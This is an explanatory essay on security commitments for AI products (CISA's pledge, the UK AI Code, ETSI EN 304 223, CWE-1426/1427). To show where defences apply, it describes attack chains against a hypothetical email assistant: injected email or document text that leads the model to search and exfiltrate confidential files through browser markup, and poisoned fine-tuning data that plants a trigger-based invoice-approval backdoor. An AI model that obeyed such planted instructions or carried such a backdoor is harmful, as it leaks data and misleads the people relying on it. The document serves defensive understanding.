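# Secure-by-design commitments for AI products: prompt injection, poisoning and the handling of model outputs

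## What secure by design means, and the three attacks on AI products

Secure by design is the principle that a software producer builds security into a product from the start and takes responsibility for its customers' security. The modern statement of it is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in April 2023 with nine other agencies, representing seven countries in all. The agencies objected that producers shipped software, waited for someone to find the flaws, and left customers to install the repairs at their own expense. CISA staff linked the paper to the new US National Cybersecurity Strategy, in which the government had just complained that end users bear too much of the burden.

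In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, compared present-day software with cars before the seat belt. Americans blamed road deaths on bad driving until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to how manufacturers designed cars, and she thought that people who blame users for missing an update make the same mistake. Another reason to focus on producers is that one improvement reaches every customer, and a product can have millions, many of them small organisations with no security staff.

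CISA and 17 partners published a longer edition in October 2023, after hundreds of people, companies and non-profits commented (CISA, *Secure-by-Design*, 2023). It has three principles. The first is that producers take ownership of customers' security outcomes, judging themselves by what happens to customers and not by effort or spending alone. This includes security by default, which means the product comes with its important protections switched on at no extra charge. CISA and its partners sharply criticize the "hardening guide", a manual of settings that customers must change before the product is safe. Such guides are often hard to find, and many assume expertise that the customer lacks. When a break-in happens because a customer left a protection off, the agencies want the producer to consider turning it on for everybody.

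The second principle is transparency. Producers should publish their threat models (written accounts of what they protect and from whom) and file complete entries, including root causes, in the CVE database, the public register of known software flaws. The agencies warn against treating a high number of entries as a bad sign, since a company that looks harder finds more flaws. The third principle is to lead from the top. Only senior executives can decide how to weigh security against features and release dates, so a company should publicly name one who is responsible for the programme. For all three principles, the agencies ask for evidence that outsiders can examine, though they concede that no single piece of it is conclusive.

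The October edition also covers makers of AI systems and models, though the agencies caution that some practices may need to be modified for them. The agencies also admit that products built this way will still have flaws. They argue for secure design on the grounds that a large share of flaws comes from a few root causes.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with one root cause. The textbook example is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A careless programmer might make a shop's website build a command by joining the words for "find the orders where the surname is" to whatever a visitor types in the surname box. The database parses the whole string as SQL, so if a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database executes it. The visitor may then be able to read, alter or delete other customers'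 records. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from CISA and the FBI, traces the flaw to this mixing of commands with user-supplied data.

A parameterised query keeps the command and the data apart. The programmer writes the command once with a placeholder in it, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`, and the database works out the command's structure from that text alone. The program sends the surname separately, as a value for the placeholder, and by then nothing in it can change the structure. If someone types SQL into the box, the database searches for a customer with that text as their surname.

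Many developers instead try to filter the input, stripping out anything that looks like a command. CISA and the FBI call this brittle because attackers often get round it and large companies struggle to apply it everywhere. A parameterised query works whatever the attacker types, so developers don't have to anticipate the attack. The producer can also enforce parameterised queries across a whole product line, with a shared code library that uses them by default and a check that catches code bypassing the library. This protects customers from one programmer's lapse without requiring them to do anything.

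Even a remedy this good can go unused for years. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered it since 2004. Twenty years later, CISA and the FBI issued an alert about a campaign that used SQL injection against a file-transfer product and hit thousands of organisations. Easterly counted ten of the thirteen defects that MITRE, a US research non-profit, had called "unforgivable" in 2007 still among its 25 most dangerous weaknesses of 2024. However, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. The two accounts are compatible because the post refers to websites and the alert to commercial products in general. On either account, breaches continued for years after the remedy became available and before it was in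 general use. David C also doubts that prompt injection will ever have a remedy of the same kind.

### An email assistant

Suppose a producer sells companies an email assistant built on a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail or draft an answer to a supplier. The program around the model gathers the producer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, the relevant emails, and passages found by searching the company's files. It joins these into one text and gives it to the model. The model writes a reply, and the program displays it in the employee's browser.

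Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, write the model's input as a context $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is the data, which includes emails, files, web pages, tool results and stored memory. The producer wants the model to follow $s$ and $u$ and to treat $d$ only as material to work with. But the model receives all three as tokens, and David C points out that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

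### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the product's maker or user. Say an outsider sends the employee an email with instructions for the assistant to find a certain kind of confidential file and include its contents in its answer. The instructions may be in a form that a human reader would not notice. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program fetches the email and adds it to the context as part of $d$. There the outsider's instructions can steer the model's next tokens much as the system prompt does. The model calls the file search, which runs with the employee's access rights, and writes what it finds into the reply.

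The first harm occurs at the file search, where a stranger's words trigger a search of files the stranger has no right to see. More harm may follow wherever the reply is sent. This is indirect injection, in which an attacker with no access to the product plants text in something the product will process. David C gives a milder example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve the application.

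In direct injection, the user is the attacker. An employee might word a request to make the assistant disclose its system prompt or search a payroll folder that the producer's instructions put off limits. Drawing on several AI vendors' documents, Damianakis and Psounis assign medium authority to the user's message and none to retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. A direct injector therefore exceeds the authority they have, while an indirect injector has none and uses the authority of a victim who may only have asked for a summary.

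Damianakis and Psounis treat the attacker's problem as a maximisation. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the text $x$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$p(x) = \Pr[\, R \text{ achieves } O \mid x \text{ is in } C \,].$$

The attacker gets a text $x$, which is $k$ tokens long, into the context $C$ through the user's message or through the data. The model then produces a response $R$, which can vary from run to run, and $p(x)$ is the probability that $R$ achieves the attacker's objective $O$ in breach of the rules. The attacker tries to maximise $p(x)$ over every possible text of $k$ tokens. A producer who tries a few known attacks and sees them fail has therefore learnt rather little about that maximum.

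Definitions of prompt injection vary, which matters to anyone reading a promise about it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, defines it more broadly as any input, even a legitimate user's, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This definition does not require an attack.

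Jailbreaking is related to prompt injection. A jailbreaker attacks the model's own safety training to get content that the model's developer trained it to refuse, while an injector overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Damianakis and Psounis show that neither category contains the other. Someone who makes a support bot recommend a competitor has injected it but has broken only the shop's rules. Someone who uses a role-play trick to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt has jailbroken it without overriding any instruction. An employee who coaxes the email assistant into explaining how to make a weapon is jailbreaking, at least in aim. The difference matters in practice to the assistant's producer because a model that refuses every forbidden question may still obey the stranger's email, whose request can look innocent.

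Researchers have carried out indirect injection against real products. Damianakis and Psounis list exploits that vendors have confirmed, including EchoLeak, which took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking anything. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that recorded incidents remain relatively few. There is good evidence that the attack works, but much less evidence of how often it has hurt anyone.

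### Unsafe use of the model's output

Whether the model's reply does further damage depends on the component that receives it, and the fault can lie entirely in ordinary code. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a producer who trusts the output in effect gives that person indirect access to the components that receive it.

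In the email assistant, the component is the browser. The outsider's email leads the model to include web markup in its reply. The program inserts the reply into the page unchanged, and the browser processes the markup as part of the producer's own site. Any script in the markup runs with the access of the employee's session. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, and it long predates language models. If the program had first converted the markup into plain characters, the employee would have seen odd-looking text and no script would have run. The same mistake on the server side can cause server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the producer's server contact an address the attacker chooses.

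If an employee believes a false summary, OWASP classifies the problem as overreliance, not improper output handling, which covers how the text is handled before it reaches the next component.

An attack can do more harm when the output triggers actions. If the producer lets the assistant send mail or change calendar entries, the assistant becomes an agent, an AI system that calls tools as well as writing text. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

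### Poisoning

Data and model poisoning happens earlier, often long before the victim does anything. The attacker tampers with training data, fine-tuning data, stored retrieval data or the model files themselves, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. OWASP lists vulnerabilities, backdoors and biases as possible results. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears.

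Suppose the producer fine-tunes its model, that is, trains it further, on a collection of past business emails, and an attacker slips in altered examples where any message that mentions a certain supplier gets a reply approving the invoice. Training adjusts the model to fit all the examples, including the altered ones. The assistant behaves normally for every customer until that supplier's name appears, when it drafts an approval. The harm occurs when an employee sends the draft, possibly months after the tampering and in a company the attacker has never contacted. The email that triggers the approval doesn't need to contain an instruction, so a check for suspicious text in the inbox would find nothing. An attacker who replaces the model file before the producer downloads it could get the same result without changing the examples.

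Stored data is easier to attack. The assistant searches company files using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage so that the program can find related ones. Someone who can edit those files can change a supplier's bank details on a reference page without altering the model. The model then repeats the false details to an employee, who pays the wrong account.

### How the attacks join

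The three attacks are often combined. Suppose contractors can write to a shared company folder, and one of them poisons the stored data by adding a page that looks like a travel policy but contains instructions for the assistant. Weeks later, an employee asks about hotel limits. The program retrieves the page and adds it to the model's context, and the model follows the instructions, which is an indirect injection. It looks up a confidential file and writes a reply with markup that makes the browser request an image from an outside server, with part of the file's contents in the image's address. The program displays the reply without checking it, so the employee sees an answer about hotels while the browser sends the data outside the company.

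Specialists would classify this event differently. Damianakis and Psounis treat memory poisoning, in which planted text persists from one session to the next, as a new channel for familiar injections. OWASP counts manipulated embedding data as poisoning. Neither classification is wrong, but a count of the attacks that a commitment covers will depend on which one the reader uses.

The links also need different fixes. Tighter control over who can write to the folder would have stopped the contractor, and a program that neutralises markup would have kept the data from leaving through the browser. But with only the second fix, the planted page could still make the assistant give the employee a false answer.

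### Pledges, guidance, codes, standards and risk lists

A commitment is any public promise a producer makes about security. Five kinds of document are relevant to what producers promise and how outsiders judge those promises.

- A pledge is a promise that a company signs publicly in its own name, such as CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, whose signatories promise a year of good-faith effort with no legal force behind it.
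- Guidance is advice that an agency addresses to producers in general and that nobody signs, like the joint paper of 2023.
- A code of practice is a set of provisions, usually from a government or an industry body, that a producer can declare it follows.
- A standard is a specification from a standards body, in wording meant to let someone check a product or company against it; ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has one on baseline security for AI, TS 104 223.
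- A risk list is a catalogue of attacks or weaknesses, such as OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, with prompt injection in first place, which its compilers publish to help developers and security staff set priorities and which puts no duty on anyone.

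## The view that AI is software and the existing pledge applies

On one view, AI producers need no new commitment, because AI is software and CISA already has a pledge for software producers. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, published on 18 August 2023, nine months before the pledge existed, CISA's AI security lead, Christine Lai, and a senior technical adviser at the agency, Jonathan Spring, argue that AI is software that does "fancy data processing", producing predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. They conclude that existing security practice should apply at every stage of an AI product's life, from design and data management through testing and incident response to retirement.

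They complain that AI engineers have avoided this practice and taken on too much technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later. The remedies they want are mostly routine. Software that opens model files should guard against code hidden in them, and its developers should use memory-safe languages, which prevent a program from accessing memory it shouldn't. AI flaws should get CVE numbers, as other software flaws do. Producers should list their models, and the data the models depend on, in a software bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components.

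Lai and Spring concede that some practices will need additions for AI, and that some problems would remain after a producer had done all the standard work. Their example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it, which can make a car behave incorrectly or hide an object from security-camera software. But they think such problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do so by breaking into the machine it runs on, and attackers already know how to do that. By this reasoning, an outsider who has stolen an administrator's password doesn't need to manipulate the email assistant with a crafted email.

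Some later experience supports their order of priorities. In a talk described in SANS's *Adversarial AI*, Julie Davila, who heads product security at the software company GitLab, says her team found two critical flaws in GitLab's AI agent platform. Both let an attacker run code remotely, and neither came from prompt injection. Members of an AI working group also told the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

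However, this evidence shows where people find flaws, but a well-built assistant can still be vulnerable to a hostile email, because even a fully patched server will pass the email to the model. EchoLeak, for example, did not depend on breaking into Microsoft's servers. Lai and Spring discuss neither prompt injection nor poisoning, and by their own condition, AI-specific attacks matter more as a producer gets better at everything else.

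### The terms of the pledge

CISA launched the Secure by Design Pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies. It covers enterprise software, whether customers run it on their own machines or use it as a cloud service. Consumer products and physical devices are out of scope, though CISA welcomes companies that want to report on them. The email assistant is in scope because its producer sells it to companies, but a chatbot app for the general public is not.

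A signatory promises to work in good faith towards seven goals over the following year. If it makes measurable progress on a goal, it should publish an explanation of how it did so within that year. If it doesn't, CISA encourages it to tell the agency what it tried and what got in the way. The signatory decides how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it. It can act on all its products at once, or start with a few and publish a roadmap for the others, so an AI product may not be included at first.

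| Goal | What the signatory works towards |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers using a second proof of identity besides a password, for instance because the product requires it by default |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that arrive with the same password for every customer |
| Vulnerability classes | Fewer flaws of one or more classes, which the signatory picks |
| Security patches | More customers with repairs installed, for instance through automatic updates |
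| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A published policy that lets the public test products, rules out legal action against good-faith testers, provides a channel for reports and allows public disclosure |
| CVE records | Timely records of serious flaws, with accurate fields for the root cause and the affected product |
| Evidence of intrusions | Logs and other means for customers to find out what an intruder did |

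### Applying the goals to an AI product

Someone who thinks the pledge is enough can apply most of this table to the email assistant as written. Multi-factor authentication matters more than usual because a thief with the user's password could use the assistant to search everything the user can open. Patching is easier than usual if the producer hosts the product, because the producer can change a filter or replace the model for every customer at once. CISA lists fixes that require no customer action as one way to meet the patching goal.

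The pledge's goal on vulnerability classes gives producers the most freedom to address flaws in AI products. A producer could choose cross-site scripting, one of CISA's own examples, for which it suggests web template frameworks with built-in protection. These frameworks neutralise markup by default, whether a person or a model wrote it, so the pledge already covers one common form of improper output handling. A more ambitious producer could choose prompt injection and report on its efforts to reduce it.

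A disclosure policy can also invite reports of prompt injection. CISA asks that the policy permit testing of the "products offered by the manufacturer", and it does not exclude AI features. Whether the policy helps depends on what the manufacturer accepts as a vulnerability, since a manufacturer could publish a policy that meets every listed criterion and still dismiss a successful injection as odd model behaviour.

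CISA mentions logs of configuration changes, sign-ins, network flows and access to data. The access logs would record the file search that a stranger's email caused the assistant to run. But the search runs with the employee's rights, so an investigator who had only those logs might conclude that the employee had opened the confidential file. The investigator also needs the text that entered the model's context and the tool calls that followed. A producer can log both under this goal, though CISA doesn't list them. CISA's example of a retention period is six months at no extra charge, which may be too short for poisoning because the damage can come long after the tampering.

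The CVE goal has a gap for hosted products. At a minimum, it calls for a record of each critical or high-impact flaw that either needs customer action or has evidence of active exploitation. If a researcher reports an injection in the hosted assistant and the producer fixes it on its own servers before anyone exploits it, neither condition applies. CISA encourages a record in such cases, but the goal doesn't include it.

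### Root causes in the Common Weakness Enumeration

A CVE record identifies the kind of mistake behind a flaw by a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that MITRE maintains. CISA also suggests that signatories analyse how the root causes of their flaws change over time, as evidence that they are reducing a class of flaw. Both the record and the analysis need a suitable CWE number, and the two entries closest to this subject are newer than the pledge.

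MITRE published CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, on 16 July 2024. The entry describes a product that calls a generative AI component and doesn't adequately check that the output fits the product's security, content or privacy policy. MITRE discourages analysts from assigning it to real flaws. The working group behind the entry wanted to publish quickly and add detail later, and MITRE warns that people often misread it. MITRE directs analysts to older entries instead, such as CWE-94 when another component executes the output as code, or CWE-116 when the product should have encoded the output. MITRE also notes, much as Lai and Spring would predict, that many flaws reported as prompt injection look like typical injection, except that the hostile text reaches the vulnerable component through a model.

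CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, followed on 19 November 2024, and analysts may use it to classify real vulnerabilities. It describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's directives. MITRE files it under command injection, a weakness of ordinary software. In its first example, a chatbot explains the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by an instruction to write a pirate poem about parrots, and the model writes it. The fix is a check that accepts only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits.

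That repair works well because a valid entry has a fixed form. An email doesn't, so the assistant's producer can't use the same repair. MITRE is also unsure how much CWE-1427 covers. Its description includes a warning about text from external sources, but in the notes for analysts MITRE suggests that indirect injection may have a different root cause. A producer that follows the notes might therefore use CWE-1427 when an employee manipulates the assistant and another number when a stranger's email does.

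Producers have started to use the entries. GitLab, for example, has signed the pledge. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a GitLab record from February 2025 that lists CWE-1427 as the root cause. The flaw could let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. The copy of the record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* links to a report on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report flaws to companies. In this case the disclosure channel, the CVE record and the root-cause field all worked as a defender of the pledge would hope.

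The counts are still small. GCVE lists 19 records under CWE-1427. The newest, from August 2026, is for a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a prompt injection bypass the request for consent before the agent runs a shell command. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three under CWE-1426, including one for GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. These counts are a poor measure of how common the attacks are, because many of the same flaws can be recorded under older CWE numbers and some flaws in hosted products don't have to be recorded at all.

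In April 2026 MITRE gathered the 17 weaknesses most relevant to AI products into a collection. Thirteen are general software weaknesses, including cross-site scripting and running with more privileges than necessary. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* attributes many public reports of AI vulnerabilities to such common weaknesses. It also plays down the distinction between control and data, which is central to David C's doubts about prompt injection. MITRE defines a weakness as insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. This definition is a good reason to include prompt injection in the catalogue, but it doesn't provide a remedy like the parameterised query.

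The other four entries are specific to AI. Two are CWE-1426 and CWE-1427. The others are CWE-1039, which covers altered inputs that fool a recognition system, and CWE-1434, added in September 2025, which covers model settings that produce too many errors. None is about poisoned training data. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates version 5.0 of the catalogue to 28 October 2026. That version lets an entry record the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises, which would suit a flaw introduced during training.

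### AI companies among the signatories

A version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* that lists 267 companies includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce, Palantir, GitHub and GitLab, all of which sell AI products alongside other software. It also includes Scale AI, which supplies training data, Moveworks, which makes an AI assistant for employees, and three AI security specialists, HiddenLayer, Lasso Security and Protect AI. Google appears in CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are not among the 267. The list has since grown to 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), so any of those three may have signed later.

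A company can do some of what the pledge covers without signing it. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws that outsiders report in its products and publishes the records. This makes it harder to credit the pledge with the records from GitLab and Amazon, since the companies might have published them anyway.

Several signatories connect the pledge with AI. Scale AI's head of security relates it to the secure development of AI, and HiddenLayer's security chief relates it to faster adoption. Jamie Thomas of IBM comes closest to Lai and Spring's view when she calls better security "primarily a matter of improving execution, not developing new interventions". None of the three mentions prompt injection, poisoning or the handling of outputs. Protect AI is more concrete. It scans the models it uses in its own software pipeline, has published a disclosure policy, and sells a scanner that looks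 for malicious code in other people's models. But it presents the pledge as a commitment to CISA's three general principles and doesn't discuss its seven goals one by one.

### What the pledge leaves out

The obvious objection is that the pledge doesn't mention AI or any of the three attacks. Its examples of vulnerability classes are SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory safety. Suppose the email assistant's producer signs the pledge, removes the unsafe SQL commands from its billing software and publishes a post about the results. It would have made good progress on the vulnerability-class goal, but its assistant would be just as likely to follow instructions from strangers.

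Defenders can reply that CISA left the goals open on purpose. CISA gives signatories discretion to allow a variety of approaches, and it presents SQL injection and the other flaws it names as examples. A fixed list of AI flaws would also have gone out of date quickly, since neither CWE-1426 nor CWE-1427 existed when the first companies signed. CISA (2023) had also already covered AI in the October guidance.

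This reply is right that a producer can work on prompt injection under the pledge and get credit for it. But the pledge also lets the producer work on something else instead, so a customer choosing an assistant can't tell from the signature whether the producer has worked on prompt injection. The customer would have to read the producer's progress report, if there is one.

Prompt injection may also not fit the goal on vulnerability classes. CISA justifies the goal by saying that producers can often prevent such classes at scale, for example with parameterised queries. Even if David C is right that prompt injection may never have such a remedy, a producer could still aim to make successful attacks rarer, because the goal is to reduce a class, not necessarily to eliminate it. The producer would then need a measure other than CVE counts, which can miss flaws that it repairs on its own servers.

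Poisoning fits the pledge worst. A producer could choose unsafe loading of model files as the class of vulnerability to reduce, which would help against code hidden in a file but not against a model that has learnt a backdoor from altered examples. None of the seven goals concerns the origin of training data. In 2023, Lai and Spring asked for models and their data to be included in the software bill of materials, but CISA did not make a bill of materials one of the pledge's goals.

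## The view that AI products need requirements of their own

The UK government reached a different conclusion than Lai and Spring did. Its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, dated 31 January 2025, starts from the claim that "AI has distinct differences to software". The differences it lists are data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, "model obfuscation" (which it doesn't define) and the way organisations manage data. The government also argues that companies in the AI supply chain need to know the minimum they should do. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are better evidence of support among interested parties than of need.

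Another argument concerned timing. In June 2023, Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems years later. The NCSC recalled her warning when it released its own guidelines that November.

### Why learned behaviour might need its own rules

The technical case for separate requirements is that a model learns its behaviour from data. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which CISA and other agencies co-published, defines machine learning as software that finds patterns in data without rules "explicitly programmed by a human". Someone reviewing the shop website from the SQL example can find and rewrite the line that joins a visitor's surname to a command, but nobody wrote a line that makes the email assistant follow a stranger's instructions, so a reviewer has no equivalent line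 to correct.

The same reasoning applies to poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), a paper by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, starts from the point that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. In an ordinary product, an attacker who alters a stored invoice changes only that invoice. But if the producer later fine-tunes a model on a collection that includes it, the alteration can affect how the product treats other customers' invoices.

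The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest, and neither wants AI producers to skip ordinary software security work. The NCSC's definition of machine learning also refers to predictions, recommendations or decisions based on statistical reasoning, nearly the same words that Lai and Spring used three months earlier. CISA, their employer, helped write the Guidelines. The UK government calls its Code an addendum to its Software Code of Practice, and many of the Code's demands also appear in CISA's pledge, including a published vulnerability disclosure policy and security updates.

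They differ over whether producers will do the additional work if nobody specifies it. A signatory of the pledge can choose SQL injection as its vulnerability class and ignore the model. A company that declares it follows the UK Code has to address the model, because the Code includes duties about training data and model files.

There is a case for waiting, however. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, says that AI security "builds on traditional cybersecurity and goes beyond it", but also describes the evidence on prompt injection, misuse of agents and poisoning as uneven. Anyone who writes detailed requirements now may require a defence that later turns out to be weak. The government and the standards bodies dealt with this risk by writing broad provisions, which have drawbacks of their own.

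### From guidelines to a European standard

The Guidelines came first. CISA counted 23 organisations behind them and stressed that they apply to all AI systems, not only the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors, although contributing didn't commit them to anything. The NCSC worded each item as something the producer already does ("you apply appropriate checks"), so a reader can't tell which items are essential and which are merely desirable.

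The UK government introduced that distinction in its Code, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, but a producer that claims to follow it has to meet every "shall" that applies to it. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should".

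The government wrote the Code intending to submit it to ETSI. The current version of the resulting ETSI document is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard numbered EN 304 223. ETSI published an earlier version under the same title in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. In its announcement of that version, ETSI (2025) listed 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles", the same numbers as in the Code.

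ETSI adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025, after a three-month approval procedure, and announced it in January 2026. The provisions are worded the same as in the April specification, and nearly the same as in the Code, but they carry more authority as a European standard. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) attributes that added authority to a vote by national standards organisations. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text as a national standard and to withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it.

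In April, ETSI classed OWASP's AI Exchange and the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as documents "necessary for the application" of the specification. In December it moved them, along with every other reference, to a list of background reading, so a producer can conform to EN 304 223 without consulting a risk list. ETSI also added a pointer to a separate specification for assessing conformity.

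### Prompt injection

The UK government and ETSI both name indirect prompt injection in their introductions as a reason for separate AI requirements. But neither mentions it in any of the 72 provisions, so a producer has to work out which of the broader duties apply to it.

The most demanding is that developers and system operators "shall ensure" that AI systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. The stranger's email to the assistant fits that definition. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, no producer can be sure of meeting this duty if it is taken literally.

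The drafters seem to have known this. A later provision warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied its controls. "Withstand" probably has to mean something like keeping the damage tolerable. But the provision sets no maximum success rate for attacks and lists no harms that the product must rule out. Producers could therefore claim to comply whether their assistants obey one hostile email in a thousand or one in ten.

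A separate duty on permissions is easier to apply. Where an AI system interacts with other systems or data, developers and operators "shall ensure" that its permissions are "only provided as required for functionality" and that someone has assessed the risk. An assistant that only summarises mail needs to read the inbox, but not to send messages, delete them or edit the calendar. A producer who gave it those extra permissions for convenience would be in breach. The duty is weaker for a more ambitious product. If the producer advertises an assistant that can answer questions from any file in the company, access to every file is required for functionality, and the risk assessment is the only remaining constraint.

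Developers also "shall manage" the risks of abilities that the product doesn't use, such as a model's ability to handle several kinds of input when the product needs only one. If the email assistant works only with text, switching off the model's ability to read images removes one place where an attacker could hide instructions.

Two other duties are less useful than they seem. The first is that organisations "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs", where sanitisation includes removing malicious content. But this duty applies "when designing the model" and when a developer revises the model after feedback or further learning, so it isn't clear that it covers an email that arrives a year after launch. The second is that organisations "shall analyse threats", and their analysis "should" address attacks specific to AI. The three examples are data poisoning, model inversion and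 membership inference, the last two being attempts to learn about the training data from the model. Prompt injection is not listed, though one would expect it to be.

The older Guidelines are more practical on this point. The NCSC and its partners name prompt injection as an example of an attack on AI, and they want producers to put "appropriate restrictions" on the actions a model can trigger, such as amending files or sending output to an outside system. They also want producers to explain riskier capabilities, leave them off until the user opts in, and log the prompts and queries that enter the system. Those logs would give investigators the evidence missing from the access logs in CISA's pledge.

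### Agents and their tools

Guidance from 2026 focuses more on what a model can do once an attacker controls its output. The security agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* at the end of April. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They also note that agents inherit the risks of their language models, including prompt injection.

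The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, to keep checking them against changing threat models, and to maintain monitoring and human oversight. A company that bought the email assistant could first let it only read and summarise messages, let it draft replies a few months later, and then decide whether to let it send them. An injection in the first months could still mislead an employee or expose a file, but it couldn't make the assistant send anything in the company's name.

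In May 2026 the NSA issued a sheet on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. With MCP, the assistant's producer can link the model to a calendar, a file store and a travel-booking service through the same kind of interface. Jamison (2026), in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*, reports that the agency still regards authentication and input validation as essential. It also warns about "dynamic tool invocation", where the system chooses its tools as it runs, and about services that trust one another without anyone having decided that they should. The NSA thinks that patching a single endpoint cannot fix these problems.

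Suppose the travel service is compromised and adds an instruction to its list of hotels. The assistant's program puts the list into the model's context, and the model responds by calling the file search. The file store receives a valid request from a trusted component, so it would return the file even if its operator had patched and authenticated everything correctly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how a compromised tool can run malicious code and can also inject prompts, because its results go straight into the model's context. MCP lets users grant access to a tool for one task only, but the Forum cautions that such controls depend on how carefully each producer implements them.

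### Poisoning

The UK government and ETSI make more specific demands about poisoning, mostly to do with records. They warn that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". Developers who use public training data therefore "shall document" how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The records "should" include the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers later report that somebody tampered with a website in a certain week, the developer can check whether it trained its model on the altered pages.

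Such records don't stop poisoning, and the recommended minimum is not mandatory. A developer who recorded "public web pages, 2025" could argue that it had met the "shall" requirement, but the entry would be useless for the check just described.

Developers also "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components they give to others. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If an attacker swaps the model file before the email assistant's producer downloads it, the producer can compute the hash, see that it doesn't match the published one and discard the file. The check doesn't help if the attacker slipped altered emails into the fine-tuning data, because the developer then trains the backdoor into the model and publishes a correct hash of the poisoned model.

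Several other duties make tampering harder. Organisations "shall protect" training data from unauthorised access, and developers "shall" keep separate environments for development and tuning. Anyone who plans to use a released model "shall re-run evaluations" on it first. System operators "should" analyse their logs for signs of poisoning and be able to restore a known good state. In 2023, the NCSC and its partners had already set a rule to treat a model from another company as "untrusted third-party code", scan it and run it in isolation.

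The definition of data poisoning in the Code and the standard covers only training datasets. It excludes the changed bank details on a supplier's reference page, which OWASP would count as poisoning. The documents still cover those details, because whoever controls the integrity of any data that an AI system needs to function is a "data custodian", with duties to track, secure and check that data.

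The NSA's *AI Data Security* has the most detail. Six agencies wrote it and released it on 22 May 2025, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Data Security* covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, which is the gradual change of real-world data away from what the model learnt. It describes two ways to poison data on the open web.

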